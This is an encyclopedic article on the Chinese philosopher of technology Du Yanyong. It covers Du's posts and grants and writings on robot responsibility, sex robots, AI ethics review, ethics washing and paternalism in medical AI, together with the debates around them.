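# Du Yanyong: career and writings on robot and AI ethics

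## Training, university posts, grants and standing in the field

Du Yanyong (杜严勇) is a Chinese philosopher of science and technology who writes on the ethics of robots and artificial intelligence. Du is a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai and previously worked at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Du's work on robots dates back to at least 2017, the year of a paper on who is morally responsible for what robots do. Later articles cover sex robots, the ethics review of AI research, ethics washing (professing ethical commitments insincerely) and AI in medicine. In 2026, Du published *AI伦理十日谈* (roughly "A Decameron of AI Ethics"), a book of conversations for general readers, with Li Xia of Shanghai Jiao Tong and Liu Bing of Tsinghua University in Beijing.

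### The discipline and its questions

In China, philosophy of science and technology is a degree subject with its own journals and learned societies. Its older name, still in daily use, is "dialectics of nature" (自然辩证法), after an unfinished manuscript by Friedrich Engels. The Journal of Dialectics of Nature, where Du has published three times since 2022, covers the philosophy, history, sociology and cultural study of science and technology. Its content is closer to what English-speaking universities call science and technology studies than to Marxist doctrine. The societies also still use the older name. On a Tongji University staff page, an associate professor with a Peking University doctorate in the subject lists membership of the Shanghai society for dialectics of nature and a seat on the national society's youth committee.

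Much of China's ethics of technology comes out of this discipline, and Du's articles tend to be practical. The abstracts of five journal articles that Du wrote or co-wrote, published in 2017, 2022, 2024, 2025 and 2026, all end with proposals. These cover who should carry responsibility, where developers should stop, how institutions should review research, what would restrain insincere firms, and how doctors and patients might share decisions with a machine.

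Robot ethics is the study of how people should design and use robots, and of who is responsible for what robots do. The philosopher Yang Tongjin (2020), in *道德关怀范围的持续扩展* ("The continuing expansion of the scope of moral concern"), places it in a longer history of ideas about moral agents and moral patients. A moral agent can treat others as morality requires, and a moral patient is owed such treatment. Yang argues that environmental ethics widened the class of patients from human beings to animals, plants and nature as a whole, and that robot ethics then expanded both classes by admitting manufactured things as possible patients and counting social robots with moral functions as agents. Yang distinguishes three types of agent and five of patient.

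Du does not share all of this expansive view of the field. Du (2017), in *机器人伦理中的道德责任问题研究* ("On the Moral Responsibility in Robot Ethics"), holds that robots do not become morally responsible as they grow more autonomous and better able to learn, and that responsibility stays with the people and organisations around them. The field therefore has at least three questions: what people owe to robots, whether robots can act morally, and who is to blame when a robot does harm. Each can be answered separately, so someone can want robots that take moral considerations into account and still refuse to blame them for anything.

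### Training and posts

The earliest firm date in Du's career comes from the 2017 paper, which *Studies in Science of Science* (科学学研究), a journal co-sponsored by a centre at Tsinghua University, received in March and printed in November. Du's affiliation was then Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and Du was already writing about robots. The bylines and press notices that date Du's posts give no degrees, so it is unknown where Du trained, in what subject, and what Du published on before robots.

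The author record at the Journal of Dialectics of Nature also gives Du's school at Shanghai Jiao Tong, the School of Marxism. This is a plausible affiliation for a philosopher of technology because dialectics of nature came into Chinese universities as a branch of Marxist theory. The record is undated and out of date. It still gives the Shanghai Jiao Tong affiliation above a list of articles that runs to June 2026, but one of those articles, Yang Jin and Du's *人工智能伦理漂洗现象及其治理* ("The Ethical Washing in AI and Its Governance", January 2025), lists both authors at Tongji's School of Humanities.

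Du moved from Shanghai Jiao Tong to Tongji at some point between November 2017 and 2024. *人工智能伦理审查* ("Ethics review of artificial intelligence"), a sole-authored 2024 article in the social science journal of Donghua University, gives Du's address as the School of Humanities at Tongji. If the Journal of Dialectics of Nature recorded Du's affiliation with the first article it lists, an April 2022 piece on sex robots, and never updated it, then Du probably left Shanghai Jiao Tong no earlier than the months before that issue. This is a guess about how the journal keeps its database.

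Du's colleague Li Xia (2026) gives Du's present rank as professor at Tongji in *只有公众“盲人摸象”式介入，才能形成AI治理闭环*, an essay for *China Science Daily* on the book the three had written. It is not clear whether Du already held that rank at Shanghai Jiao Tong.

### Grants

Research grants are a good indication of rank in the Chinese humanities because their main source, the National Social Science Fund of China, sorts its awards into classes shown in the project number. Each number gives the year, a letter for the class, two letters for the discipline and a serial number. For example, two philosophy projects at Jilin University in 2020 received awards in the lower classes: 20AZX016 in the "key" class (重点项目) and 20BZX014 in the "general" class (一般项目). Youth projects, for younger researchers, rank alongside general ones.

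"Major projects" (重大项目) rank above all of these, and their numbers contain the letters ZD, from the Chinese word for "major". They are large team grants. The National Social Science Fund publishes a list of research directions and invites teams to bid on them; the 2020 list included the spread of Leninism in China before 1949, the making of a dictionary of hermeneutics and a new general history of the philosophy of Chinese medicine. The scholar who leads a winning team is called the chief expert, a title people display. Fudan University, also in Shanghai, lists it as the "position" of its philosopher Xu Yingjin, ahead of his education and publications.

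Major projects are also scarce. Southeast University's *2020年科研成果* (2021) lists the year's research results from its humanities school in Nanjing, including eleven projects won from the Fund. Only one was major. Five were general, four were youth projects, and one was a grant for finishing work already well advanced.

Du's publications name two projects. The 2017 paper acknowledges 机器人伦理问题研究, "Research on the ethical problems of robots", but gives no funder or grant number, so the project's grant level is unknown. The 2024 article acknowledges a major project of the Fund, number 20&ZD041, awarded in 2020. Another 2024 article, on using AI to simulate the dead, lists the same number.

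It is unclear whether Du was the chief expert of 20&ZD041, or what the project was called. It was probably not 人工智能伦理风险防范研究 ("Research on preventing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence"), a major project from the same year, although the abstract of Du's 2024 article opens in almost the same words, calling ethics review an important means of preventing AI's ethical risks. Southeast University's list credits a major project of exactly that title to one of its own philosophers, Yue Jin (岳瑨), and Tian Haiping (2025) acknowledges it in *人与类人之间的道德前景* ("The Moral Prospects Between Humans and AI Agents") under a different number, 20ZDA040.

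The Fund may have awarded one topic to two competing teams under consecutive numbers, Yue Jin's and another that Du led or belonged to. Alternatively, 20&ZD041 may have a different title altogether. The first explanation is somewhat more attractive because it would account for both the neighbouring numbers and the wording of Du's abstract, but it is still a conjecture. An acknowledgement also does not identify a project's leader. Tian, who works at Beijing Normal University, acknowledges a project whose title Southeast University lists under Yue Jin's name, so scholars evidently publish on major grants that somebody else leads. The only certainty is that a major project of 2020 funded at least one article that Du wrote alone.

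### Standing among colleagues

Du can be compared with Yang Qingfeng, a professor of philosophy of technology at Fudan University whose major-project grant is not in doubt. Yang's project, 20&ZD045, is on human enhancement technology and runs from 2020 to 2025. Its number is four away from that of the project that funded Du. The grants Fudan lists for Yang rose in level, from a Shanghai city grant in 2010 for work on the American philosopher of technology Don Ihde, to a Ministry of Education grant in 2013, a general project at national level in 2014, and then the major project. Du's robot project may have been a similar earlier step, but its level is unclear because its funder is not identified.

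According to Fudan University, Yang Qingfeng is a former chair of the philosophy department at Shanghai University and secretary-general of the city's association for dialectics of nature, has written five books, and has made research visits to Dartmouth College in the United States and Swinburne University of Technology in Australia. There is no comparable list for Du. No office in a learned society or seat on an ethics committee appears in Li's essay or in the author record at the Journal of Dialectics of Nature. This is weak evidence that Du has held no such positions, since book notices and journal databases don't usually list them.

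Du's professional circle does not obviously overlap with Yang Qingfeng's, at least in one recent case. In July 2026 a Fudan team led by Yang published *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对*, a report on the changing risks of an age of superintelligence, for a forum at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference. The report names nine expert advisers, two scientific advisers and twelve writers. The advisers come from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, Renmin University, Peking University and elsewhere, and one, Yan Hongxiu, is from Shanghai Jiao Tong. Du is not on any of the three lists. Think tanks choose their own advisers, so one panel is not a measure of anyone's reputation.

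One citation is a more favourable sign, though a small one. In April 2021 Wu Hong and Du published a paper on moving AI ethics from principles to action. Within two months Liu Lu, Yang Xiaolei and Gao Wen (2021) cited it in *我国人工智能伦理监管需求分析及对策研究*, an analysis of what China needs from the ethical supervision of AI. Their article appeared in a journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, which also funded it through two advisory projects, and their affiliations at Peking University were in law and computer science. Du's work had therefore reached people outside philosophy who were writing about policy. The journal received their manuscript in February, before Wu and Du's paper came out, and they revised it at the end of April, which suggests that they added the reference while revising.

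The abstracts of two surveys of the field give no basis for ranking Du high or low. Hou Naizhen (2022), in *中国国内のAI倫理研究の現状について*, written in Japanese, covers Chinese AI ethics from July 2017 to January 2021, starting four months before Du's robot responsibility paper came out and ending three years after it. Hou's abstract highlights Chen Xiaoping, who heads the ethics committee that the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence set up in 2019, and the debate over an essay on Confucian robot ethics by Liu Jilu (刘纪璐). It also mentions the question of whether AI is, or could become, a subject in its own right, where Du's 2017 argument would belong. Sun Yujia, Guo Xueli and colleagues (2025), writing from a business school, review the literature in *人工智能伦理问题与治理对策综述研究* and sort it by what AI systems do: gathering data, classifying and predicting, acting as agents or advisers, and keeping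 people company. Their abstract singles out no individual scholar. The case for Du's influence has to rest on firmer evidence, such as the 2021 citation.

Du wrote the articles of 2017, 2022 and 2024 alone and is listed second on three others, after Wu Hong (2021), Yang Jin (2025) and Lv Yujing (2026). The bylines do not identify any of the three as Du's student. Some may have been, since senior scholars are often listed second on papers with their doctoral students and Yang Jin belongs to Du's school at Tongji, but Wu Hong may just as well have been a colleague.

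The 2026 book is perhaps the best evidence of how peers see Du. According to Li, Liu Bing telephoned at the beginning of December 2025 to propose that the two of them write a small book on AI ethics with Du, and the talks took place that winter in a hotel in Shanghai's Minhang district. Although Liu proposed the book, Du's name comes first on the cover. Li also wrote about the book in a *People's Daily* essay, which 中国军网 (China Military Online) reposted as *AI时代，公众的参与度越高，越有可能引导技术向善* in December 2026. The essay describes the three authors as one old, one middle-aged and one young. Several doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers joined their conversations, though Li does not mention whose students they were.

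## Robot ethics: responsibility, companion robots and robot rights

Du was writing about robots before the 2017 paper on responsibility. Du's earliest firmly dated publication is a 2014 article, 现代战争机器人的伦理困境 ("The ethical dilemmas of modern war robots"), listed in the bibliography of Tencent Research Institute's *War Robots* (2021), a chapter in a book on artificial intelligence. A short article on machine ethics, 机器伦理刍议, followed in 2016.

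In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asked who should be held responsible when an autonomous weapon takes part in an atrocity. Sparrow considered the programmers, the commanding officer and the machine itself, and concluded that none of them could fairly be blamed. Since a just war requires that somebody be responsible for its deaths, Sparrow argued that armies should not use such weapons. Chinese military writers now share some of this worry. In July 2025, the South China Morning Post reported on an analysis in the People's Liberation Army's newspaper that called for "ethical and legal research" on humanoid robots and warned of indiscriminate killing if armies used them widely. Du's 2017 paper addresses the question of responsibility for robots in general and gives a less drastic answer than Sparrow's.

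### Who answers for what a robot does

Du holds that moral responsibility, meaning being the proper target of blame or praise for an outcome, stays with people and organisations however autonomous robots become. The Chinese abstract lists designers, manufacturers, users, government bodies and organisations of various kinds, which includes the people who license and regulate robots. The English abstract lists only the first three groups.

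In Du's view, holding parties responsible requires naming them, spelling out their responsibilities, and having working mechanisms to enforce those responsibilities. Otherwise the result is "organised irresponsibility", in which many parties contribute to a harm and none can be held to account for it. Each can say, often truthfully, that its own contribution was small and that the harm also depended on someone else's.

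Du then turns to driverless cars, which the 2026 book also discusses. Du reports that most legal scholars who had studied them favoured placing liability on manufacturers, sellers and users, and did not think the car itself could be liable. The English abstract goes further and presents this majority view as proof that Du's division of moral responsibility is reasonable.

The legal majority supports Du's claim that the car is the wrong party to hold responsible, but gives much less support to the claim that the others deserve moral blame. The law often makes a manufacturer pay for a defective product even without proof that it was careless, partly because manufacturers can insure themselves and spread the cost. A lawyer can therefore want the manufacturer to pay while believing that nobody did anything blameworthy.

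Some lawyers also disagree about the car. Shi Guanbin (2019), a law professor at Hainan University, argues in *人工智能民事主体资格论* ("On the civil-subject status of artificial intelligence") that the law could treat an AI system as a party. Companies pay their debts from registered capital, and compulsory insurance could serve the same purpose for a driverless car. Shi sees no urgency, since existing law is still adequate, and thinks the choice should depend on what serves human interests. The proposal concerns the source of payment, and adopting it would not require anyone to believe that a car can be guilty.

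A hypothetical crash shows how Du's scheme might work. A driverless taxi hits a cyclist who is carrying a ladder at dusk. The designers trained its software on very few cyclists with large loads. The manufacturer knew of two near misses and sold the car anyway. The taxi company had put off cleaning the sensors, and city officials had opened the district to driverless cars without asking for tests in poor light. Without agreed duties, these four parties would blame one another. Under Du's scheme, they would have agreed beforehand who tests for unusual loads, who must report a near miss, who maintains the sensors and who can close a district. An investigator could then match each failure to a duty. The passenger is also a "user" but had no duty relevant to the crash, so the scheme would need to distinguish people who ride in robots from companies that operate them.

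Including governments on the list is realistic, because an authority that can stop issuing licences is also answerable for those it has granted. Tong Shijun (2026), a philosopher at East China Normal University, cites an article in which Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, says that China stopped issuing new self-driving licences after driverless taxis caused a traffic jam in Wuhan that April.

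### The responsibility gap

In another version of the invented case, everybody did their job. The designers tested for ladders, the sensors were clean and the officials asked for every sensible trial. But the car kept learning from traffic after it left the factory, and in the week before the crash it picked up a pattern that nobody could have predicted, which led it to classify the cyclist as part of a parked van.

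The philosopher Andreas Matthias described this problem in 2004 and called it the "responsibility gap". People are normally to blame for what a machine does only if they could foresee and control it. The makers of a learning machine did not write the rules it ends up following and cannot predict them, so blaming the makers seems unfair. Blaming the machine is not appropriate either. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, a doctoral thesis at the University of York, asks who, "if anyone", is responsible in such cases. The possibility that no one is responsible is the difficulty for Du. Jiang Xuefei, in a Japanese paper on three problems for machine ethics, describes one possible solution, recognising the machine as a moral agent. In the 2017 paper, Du rejects this solution, at least if it means that the machine carries the blame.

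Du's allocation still answers a good part of the objection. In many real accidents somebody has neglected something, and "we could not have known" may only mean that nobody ran the test. People who choose to release a machine that keeps learning also know that it will make errors they did not foresee. It is fair to require them to monitor the machine, limit what it can learn on the road and compensate those it injures.

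The allocation does not help where everyone took reasonable care. Du could say that the makers are still to blame, but that would be blaming them for bad luck. Or Du could say that they are responsible in a weaker sense and owe the victim an explanation, repairs and money. This weaker sense is easier to defend, but it looks more like legal liability than the moral responsibility in the paper's title. Cheng and Zhang (2025), in *The Mechanism of Responsibility Generation and the Logic of Ethical Governance*, also refuse to equate an AI system's agency with moral personhood. They respond to the gap by rethinking what responsibility is, whereas Du mainly asks how to divide it.

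### Robots with rights and duties

Other Chinese philosophers would assign robots some responsibility. Sun (2024), in *The Subject Status, Rights, Responsibilities and Obligations of Intelligent Robots*, expects that intelligent robots may claim rights that only humans have had, and holds that they should then take on matching responsibilities. Although Sun links the two, Du's argument that robots bear no responsibility leaves open whether they can have rights, since babies have rights without bearing any responsibility.

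Yang Tongjin calls social robots "imperfect" moral agents, which have some but not all of the rights of a normal adult, and compares them with teenagers, who are only partly responsible for what they do. In Yang's view, adults must supervise and teach both groups, which in practice leaves much of the responsibility with humans, where Du also places it. Yang and Du are also discussing different machines. A footnote limits Yang's argument to social robots built on strong AI that closely resemble mature human beings in appearance, behaviour and reasoning, such as Ava from the film *Ex Machina*, whereas Du writes about driverless cars. They still disagree about whether more autonomy and more learning could ever make robots responsible, but Du denies only that robots can bear responsibility "independently", which does not quite rule out their sharing it.

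Most of Yang's arguments for giving robots moral consideration do not depend on a robot having an inner life. One, drawn from Aquinas and Kant on animals, is that people who get used to cruelty to robots may become cruel to people. Another is that abusing a helpful robot damages the abuser's own character. These are good reasons to behave well around robots, but they protect human interests. Yang's behaviourist argument gives the robot standing of its own. Yang argues that because we cannot see into other people's minds, and we judge companies by what they do without asking about their feelings, we should treat robots that behave much like people in much the same way as people. This argument is more ambitious but weaker, since engineers can build a machine to imitate the behaviour we normally take as evidence of a mind.

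Others reject the starting point. Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, argue that machines are not the kind of thing that can be granted or denied rights. Tong would permanently reserve the first-person standpoint for human beings and let AI be an assistant or, at most, an agent acting for somebody. Yang Qingfeng of Fudan University takes a middle position, proposing in an interview with Xinmin Weekly (2025) that humanoid robots be treated as "potential others" instead of mere tools. Firm rules would govern how they interact with people and how far their rights extend, but they would have some room for unsupervised learning. However, the more a robot learns without supervision, the wider the responsibility gap becomes.

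### Sex robots and the case for a ban

Du (2022), in *The Ethical Debates About Sex Robots and Its Reflections*, applies robot ethics to a product that companies were already selling. Du reports that in surveys from many countries some people say they would have sex with a robot, though the percentage is not high. Qiu and Cheng (2025), in *Would Confucianism Support Companion Robots?*, collect figures showing that the answers depend heavily on the question. In one study, men's acceptance of such robots was 43% higher than women's. In another, women were clearly negative about sex robots but fairly neutral about robots for platonic love. Among Chinese people aged 18 to 29, 35.3% of women and 33.3% of men preferred companion robots for non-sexual emotional bonds. The fact that about a third of both sexes gave this answer is more striking than the small difference between them, which Qiu and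 Cheng treat as meaningful.

Du lists several disputes about sex robots: whether they objectify women, what consent and rape could mean when one party is a machine, whether users are deceived or deceive themselves, whether users become more isolated, and whether people should campaign against the products. The case for a campaign rests mostly on objectification and consent. Kathleen Richardson, as summarised by Yang Tongjin, argues that sex robots turn women and children into objects, encourage sexual abuse, weaken users' empathy for their partners and feed the sex trade. Sinziana Gutiu adds that sex with a robot that cannot consent has the character of rape, and may teach users that a human partner's consent is also optional.

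This case is stronger than it may seem because the people at risk are third parties who had no say in the purchase. The buyer's privacy therefore does not settle the matter. There is also no easy technical fix. Yang proposes requiring users to obtain the robot's consent, but a manufacturer would decide when the robot agrees, and could sell a model that always does. It could also sell one that refuses, to customers who want to override the refusal.

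Whether using a sex robot makes people treat human partners worse is an empirical question, and the campaigners lack evidence that it does. Defenders of the robots complain that their opponents rarely present data. The complaint is fair, but it does little to support the defenders' own position, since they have no long record of harmless use to cite either.

Du favours regulating sex robots. The paper recommends "positive sexuality, positive psychology and positive technology" as a basis for future research, which shifts attention towards what might improve people's lives. It then proposes building sex robots as artificial moral agents, setting a bottom line for their development and use, improving ethical norms and creating a comprehensive system of risk prevention. These proposals assume that some sex robots will exist. The bottom line could still ban certain products completely, most obviously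 robots that look like children, but Du does not specify in the abstract where to draw it.

### The Confucian dispute and the 2026 market

The Chinese argument about these machines became sharper after Du's paper. In 2024 Fang Xudong published a Confucian defence of companion robots, which Qiu and Cheng summarise and criticise. Fang takes the core of traditional "wifely virtue" to be gentleness, obedience and loyalty. He argues that engineers can program all three into a robot, and that since a robot is a thing, its servitude wrongs nobody. On this view, Confucians could keep the virtue without being accused of oppressing women.

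Chen Ming replied in 2025 that wifely virtue makes sense only as part of having children and continuing a family, which a robot cannot do. Wang Pei replied that Fang's position is really a form of individualism, a way of escaping human relationships. Qiu and Cheng object on historical grounds that early Confucians put respect at the centre of marriage, and that the doctrine that the husband rules the wife came only with the Han dynasty. In *Sexual tools rather than perfect partners*, Xu Hanhui (2024) considers the more modest Confucian view that a sex robot may be a tool but never a perfect partner, and asks whether that view would still hold if the robot also offered emotional support and did the housework.

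Qiu and Cheng's own objection falls under Du's heading of self-deception. The user has to see the robot as somebody to feel loved by it, but as property to avoid any obligation towards it. Holding both beliefs violates the Confucian demand for sincerity, and Qiu and Cheng fear that it also dulls people's sense of responsibility towards one another. The objection is persuasive for users who believe the robot loves them back, but less so for those who knowingly enjoy the pretence, as people enjoy novels. Qiu and Cheng would accept robots that clean, wash dishes and give couples more time together.

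The market has gone the other way. Hu (2026) reports in *DroidUp CEO Warns of Ethical Risks Around Emotional Companion Robots* that the Chinese company Ubtech launched a series of lifelike androids on 30 June 2026, designed for emotional companionship rather than chores. They cost between 119,800 and 990,000 yuan (about $17,600 to $146,000), and by early July Ubtech had 13,361 pre-orders. In 2025, it sold 1,079 of its full-sized industrial humanoids. Li Qingdu, who runs the rival firm DroidUp, told Hu that large language models have made robots for companionship easier to build than robots for housework.

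China's interim measures on human-like AI services came into force on 15 July 2026. They ban content that fosters emotional dependence, damages users' real relationships or manipulates them into unreasonable decisions. Companies may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors, and need a guardian's consent to provide any human-like interactive service to children under fourteen. The measures set a bottom line of the general kind Du called for, and deal directly with isolation and manipulation. They also prohibit pornographic content, but none of the provisions Hu describes addresses the main issues in the case for a ban, which are the objectification of women and what a robot's "consent" would mean.

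### Moral agents that nobody can blame

One of Du's two papers denies robots moral responsibility, and the other proposes building some robots as moral agents. A distinction that Yan Kunru (2019), in *Robot Ethics*, draws from foreign scholars resolves most of the apparent conflict. Robot ethics is about human conduct, while machine ethics concerns how machines can behave ethically towards humans. Du's claim about blame belongs to robot ethics, and the proposal about sex robots belongs to machine ethics. The papers are consistent if an artificial moral agent is a machine built to take moral considerations into account when it acts, whether or not anyone can blame it.

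James Moor's classification of ethical agents, which Yang Tongjin uses, has a category for such a machine. The lower levels cover machines whose actions merely have ethical consequences and machines designed to be safe. An "explicit" ethical agent has moral principles in its software and can reason from them. A "full" ethical agent makes clear moral judgements with considerable autonomy, which is usually thought to require consciousness, intentionality and free will. Du can therefore call for explicit agents and deny that they are full agents without contradiction.

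Some writers use the term less modestly. Yang quotes Colin Allen, a leading writer on moral machines, as saying that the ultimate goal should be agents worthy of moral praise, and anything that can deserve praise can presumably deserve blame too. Cheng Haidong, Hu Xiaocong and Chen Fan (2024), in *Distributed Moral Mechanism*, want norms to emerge from the interaction of people and AI agents, with moral responsibility distributed in the process. If the machines receive a share of that responsibility, the proposal is hard to reconcile with Du's 2017 position. Luo Ao and Li Tao, writing in the journal that published Du's sex-robot paper, call AI a moral "quasi-subject". But their remedies, such as designing with values in mind and governing through many parties, all rely on people to act, so Du could accept them without accepting the label.

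There is still a practical tension between letting a robot use its own judgment and being able to foresee what it will do. Suppose a companion robot is built to refuse requests that would harm its user or somebody else, and it fails to refuse one. On the 2017 view, its designers and manufacturer must answer for this. They can reasonably be expected to know what the robot will do if they gave it a short list of fixed rules. A robot that can weigh each situation for itself may refuse more wisely most of the time, but they will be less able to foresee when it will go wrong.

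## AI ethics in practice: governance, medicine and the public

Designers who cannot foresee what a machine will do need someone else to check their work. Much of what Du has published since 2021 is about who sets the standards for these checks, who applies them, and how to deal with firms that only pretend to meet them. Du's subject has also widened from robots to AI in general, including hospital software and programs that imitate the dead.

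### From principles to review

AI ethics already had many sets of principles by 2021. Yang and Du (2025), in *The Ethical Washing in AI and Its Governance*, cite Wu Hong and Du's paper from that year, 人工智能伦理治理: 从原则到行动 ("AI ethics governance: from principles to action"), for the observation that sets of principles that look very different in fact converge. They also place it among work that at least partly defends principles and suggests how to stop firms from faking them. If the principles already converge, writing more will achieve little, and the remaining task is to get people to act on the existing ones.

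Du seems to have become less confident about this. Yang and Du mention the convergence but insist that the principles and schemes still do not form a single standard.

Official policy was also moving towards practice. In September 2021, China's national committee on AI governance issued its *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence*, with six basic requirements and eighteen specific ones. They apply to anyone who manages, develops, supplies or uses AI, so ordinary users formally had ethical duties well before Du's 2026 book. However, somebody still has to check whether a given project meets the requirements.

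Du (2024), in *Ethics review of artificial intelligence*, considers review by researchers themselves, by their peers and by institutions. Du reports that academics and technology companies have begun such reviews but are still working out the standards, and that each kind of review faces difficulties. The abstract does not list these difficulties, but some are easy to guess. Researchers tend to think well of their own projects, peers may share their blind spots, and a company that profits from a project is a poor judge of it. Du wants to strengthen all three kinds of review, which makes sense if they fail for different reasons. A peer from another university has no stake in the company's profits, and a company board may stop a project that an enthusiastic researcher would have approved.

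Du also planned a set of three articles on the ethical governance of AI for the January 2025 issue of the Journal of Dialectics of Nature. The opening article, Xia Yonghong's *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argues for moving beyond "value alignment", the effort to make AI systems follow human values, towards a "value symbiosis" of mutual benefit and recognition. According to the editor's note above the article, ethical governance is more flexible and agile than law, and will therefore remain an important part of AI governance for a long time. That is reasonable for a technology that changes faster than parliaments can legislate. But the same flexibility lets a firm look good with little effort by choosing principles it already satisfies, which it cannot do with laws.

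### Ethics washing

The second article in the set, by Yang and Du, is about firms that exploit this freedom. Yang was then a doctoral student at Tongji. The article's funding note gives the title of major project 20&ZD041 as "Research on preventing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence", so two major projects of 2020 did share that name.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi adapted the idea of ethics washing from "greenwashing", which means making a product look better for the environment than it is. Yang and Du describe ethics washing as a sequence in which a firm faces an ethical problem, takes an action that does not solve it, and then uses misleading information to present the action as a solution. The motive is hypocritical, because the firm wants to look ethical more than it wants to fix anything, and the outcome is false, because the appearance has no substance.

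If washing requires both a false outcome and hypocrisy, the definition leaves out some cases that critics might want to include. It excludes a firm that honestly tries to remove bias from its software and fails, because the outcome is false but the firm isn't hypocritical. It also excludes a firm that protects its users' privacy purely for good press, which is hypocritical but does protect their privacy.

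Yang and Du see ethics washing as worse than greenwashing in some respects. Nearly everyone accepts that protecting the environment is good, so a polluter has to argue against a shared standard. AI ethics has no equally strong consensus, so a company can engage in what Floridi calls "digital ethics shopping", choosing or adjusting principles until they justify what it already does. AI also has so many uses that a false assurance can affect privacy, discrimination and much else at once.

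One of their examples is a well-known video site (YouTube, according to their reference). They report that its senior managers had consistently voiced support for climate policy while its algorithm recommended large amounts of false climate information. A lawmaker asked for an explanation in January 2020.

To call the company's statements false, Yang and Du have to read them as accepting a responsibility that the company then neglected. Support for climate policy is not strictly a promise about recommendations, and a company could back a carbon tax and still run a careless algorithm. Their reading is fair, though, because the company influences what people believe about the climate mainly by recommending videos.

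Hypocrisy is much harder to establish. A system that promotes whatever people watch will promote false videos if people watch them, even if nobody at the company wants it to. The managers may have meant what they said and had little idea what the software was doing. Under Yang and Du's definition, that would be negligence rather than ethics washing.

Outsiders cannot know what managers were thinking, but they can find out what a company knew and what it did next. The lawmaker's question is useful because the managers could no longer plead ignorance after it. If they had then repeated their statements and left the recommendations unchanged, the innocent explanation would have become much less plausible. It would also be telling if a company made a public claim that its own tests had already contradicted, or lobbied against a rule that it praised in public.

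Microsoft cut its ethics and society team in 2023. Yang and Du cite former members who told reporters that leaders under competitive pressure had lost patience with long-term ethical questions. This is better evidence of motive than outsiders usually get, but it shows a change of priorities, so Microsoft's leaders may still have been sincere when they set up the team. People who have lost their jobs may also judge their former employer harshly.

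Regulators may not need to establish hypocrisy. It matters for moral blame, but a false claim is enough to justify ordering a correction. In many countries, consumer law lets an authority act against a misleading claim without proving that anyone meant to mislead.

Yang and Du trace ethics washing to the motives of several groups. Makers want profit. The scholars and institutions that supply principles want recognition, and some have ties to the companies. Consumers want safety and privacy, and officials want public order. Yang and Du argue that consumers and officials also create the demand for washing, because people who are anxious about AI ask for reassurance and a convincing display of ethics provides it. Makers can keep up the display because they know far more about their products than anyone else, and because checking a claim costs more than consumers, and often regulators, can afford.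 Yang and Du add that since nobody can guarantee that sincere measures will work, a firm may decide that it might as well fake them and save the money.

The institutional remedies address these gaps in knowledge and cost. Firms would disclose how they designed and tested their products' ethical safeguards, within the limits of trade secrecy. Public bodies would help consumers complain and gather evidence, and third parties would join in supervision, partly to stop regulators and firms from becoming too close. Yang and Du also expect ethics review to help, although they report a widespread fear that some companies' ethics committees have come to exist only for show, since outsiders hear little about how they work. Requiring committees to publish their decisions would make it harder for companies to use them this way.

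The remedies in moral psychology are odder, because most of them are aimed at the public, although the diagnosis starts from hypocrisy in firms. They are teaching the public to hold realistic expectations, involving the people affected in product development, and, after a scandal, offering victims psychological help and rebuilding public confidence. Hardly any of this would make a firm less hypocritical, so that is left to the institutions.

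### Red lines and control

The same article contains the clearest statement about safety and control in Du's recent work. In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission produced guidelines for trustworthy AI. An early draft had red lines against lethal autonomous weapons, against scoring citizens and, in principle, against AI systems that people cannot understand or control, but the final version dropped them. Yang and Du cite press reports that an industry association of 65 technology companies, including Google, Apple and Microsoft, had pushed for the deletion. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group, called the result ethics washing.

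Yang and Du have no doubt that explicit red lines like these would help prevent ethical risks. Their position is firmer than Du's earlier call for a "bottom line" on sex robots because it specifies what would be prohibited. A strict ban on systems that people cannot understand would cover most of the AI now in use, since engineers cannot fully explain the behaviour of large neural networks. A ban on systems that people cannot control would be narrower and easier to defend, and the draft's phrase "in principle" left room for exceptions. Yang and Du do not discuss where they would set the threshold.

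They want ethicists to have more influence, and point out that only four of the group's 52 experts were ethicists. But they also list scholars among the people whose interests contribute to ethics washing, which is a reason for caution about giving ethicists more influence.

### When the computer knows best

Medical paternalism means making decisions for patients, in the name of their own good, that they could make themselves. Traditionally, the doctor decided and the patient agreed. Lv Yujing, another doctoral student at Tongji, and Du argue in *Ethical Dilemmas and Governance of Paternalism in Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that AI is reviving this paternalism. They define machine paternalism as AI making decisions with little or no involvement from doctor or patient, but most of their examples are milder. In these, the software gives advice and people look no further.

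A program might rank five treatments. The other four remain available, but the patient may not understand how the program produced the ranking, or may feel pressure to accept its first choice. The doctor can be in a similar position, because people tend to trust a machine's output over their own judgement, which psychologists call automation bias. A busy doctor may simply pass the recommendation on. The patient then faces what Lv and Du call a double authority, in which the doctor and the program appear to agree, although the doctor may only be repeating the program's recommendation.

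Over time, doctors may also lose the ability to disagree with AI systems. Lv and Du cite a system that reads breast X-rays at least as well as radiologists, and worry that doctors who rely on such tools will let their skills decline. Biased data is another problem. Developers in Heidelberg trained a melanoma detector on more than 100,000 images of white people's skin, so it may do worse for everyone else while appearing neutral.

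Lv and Du's best clinical example is the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial program that hundreds of American hospitals installed to give early warning of sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill quickly. A 2021 study of almost 28,000 patients found that the model missed 67% of cases, and Lv and Du add that it issued misleading and repetitive alerts. Nurses and doctors would have to notice the missed cases unaided, and they might look less hard because the program had not alerted them.

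Lv and Du contrast it with another program, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, which has shown potential to improve outcomes for sepsis patients. This system does not interrupt staff with pop-ups or phone calls, and staff decide whether and how to respond to its alerts. Lv and Du present it as a model of how software can support a doctor's authority. The comparison is suggestive, but it cannot show that leaving doctors free to decide helped, because the two programs may differ in many ways besides how they deliver alerts.

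They propose that patients should see their own data, give informed consent, and be able to opt out of AI diagnosis and reject any decision a program recommends. They also want doctors to keep limited authority as experts, so that an algorithm's advice is never final.

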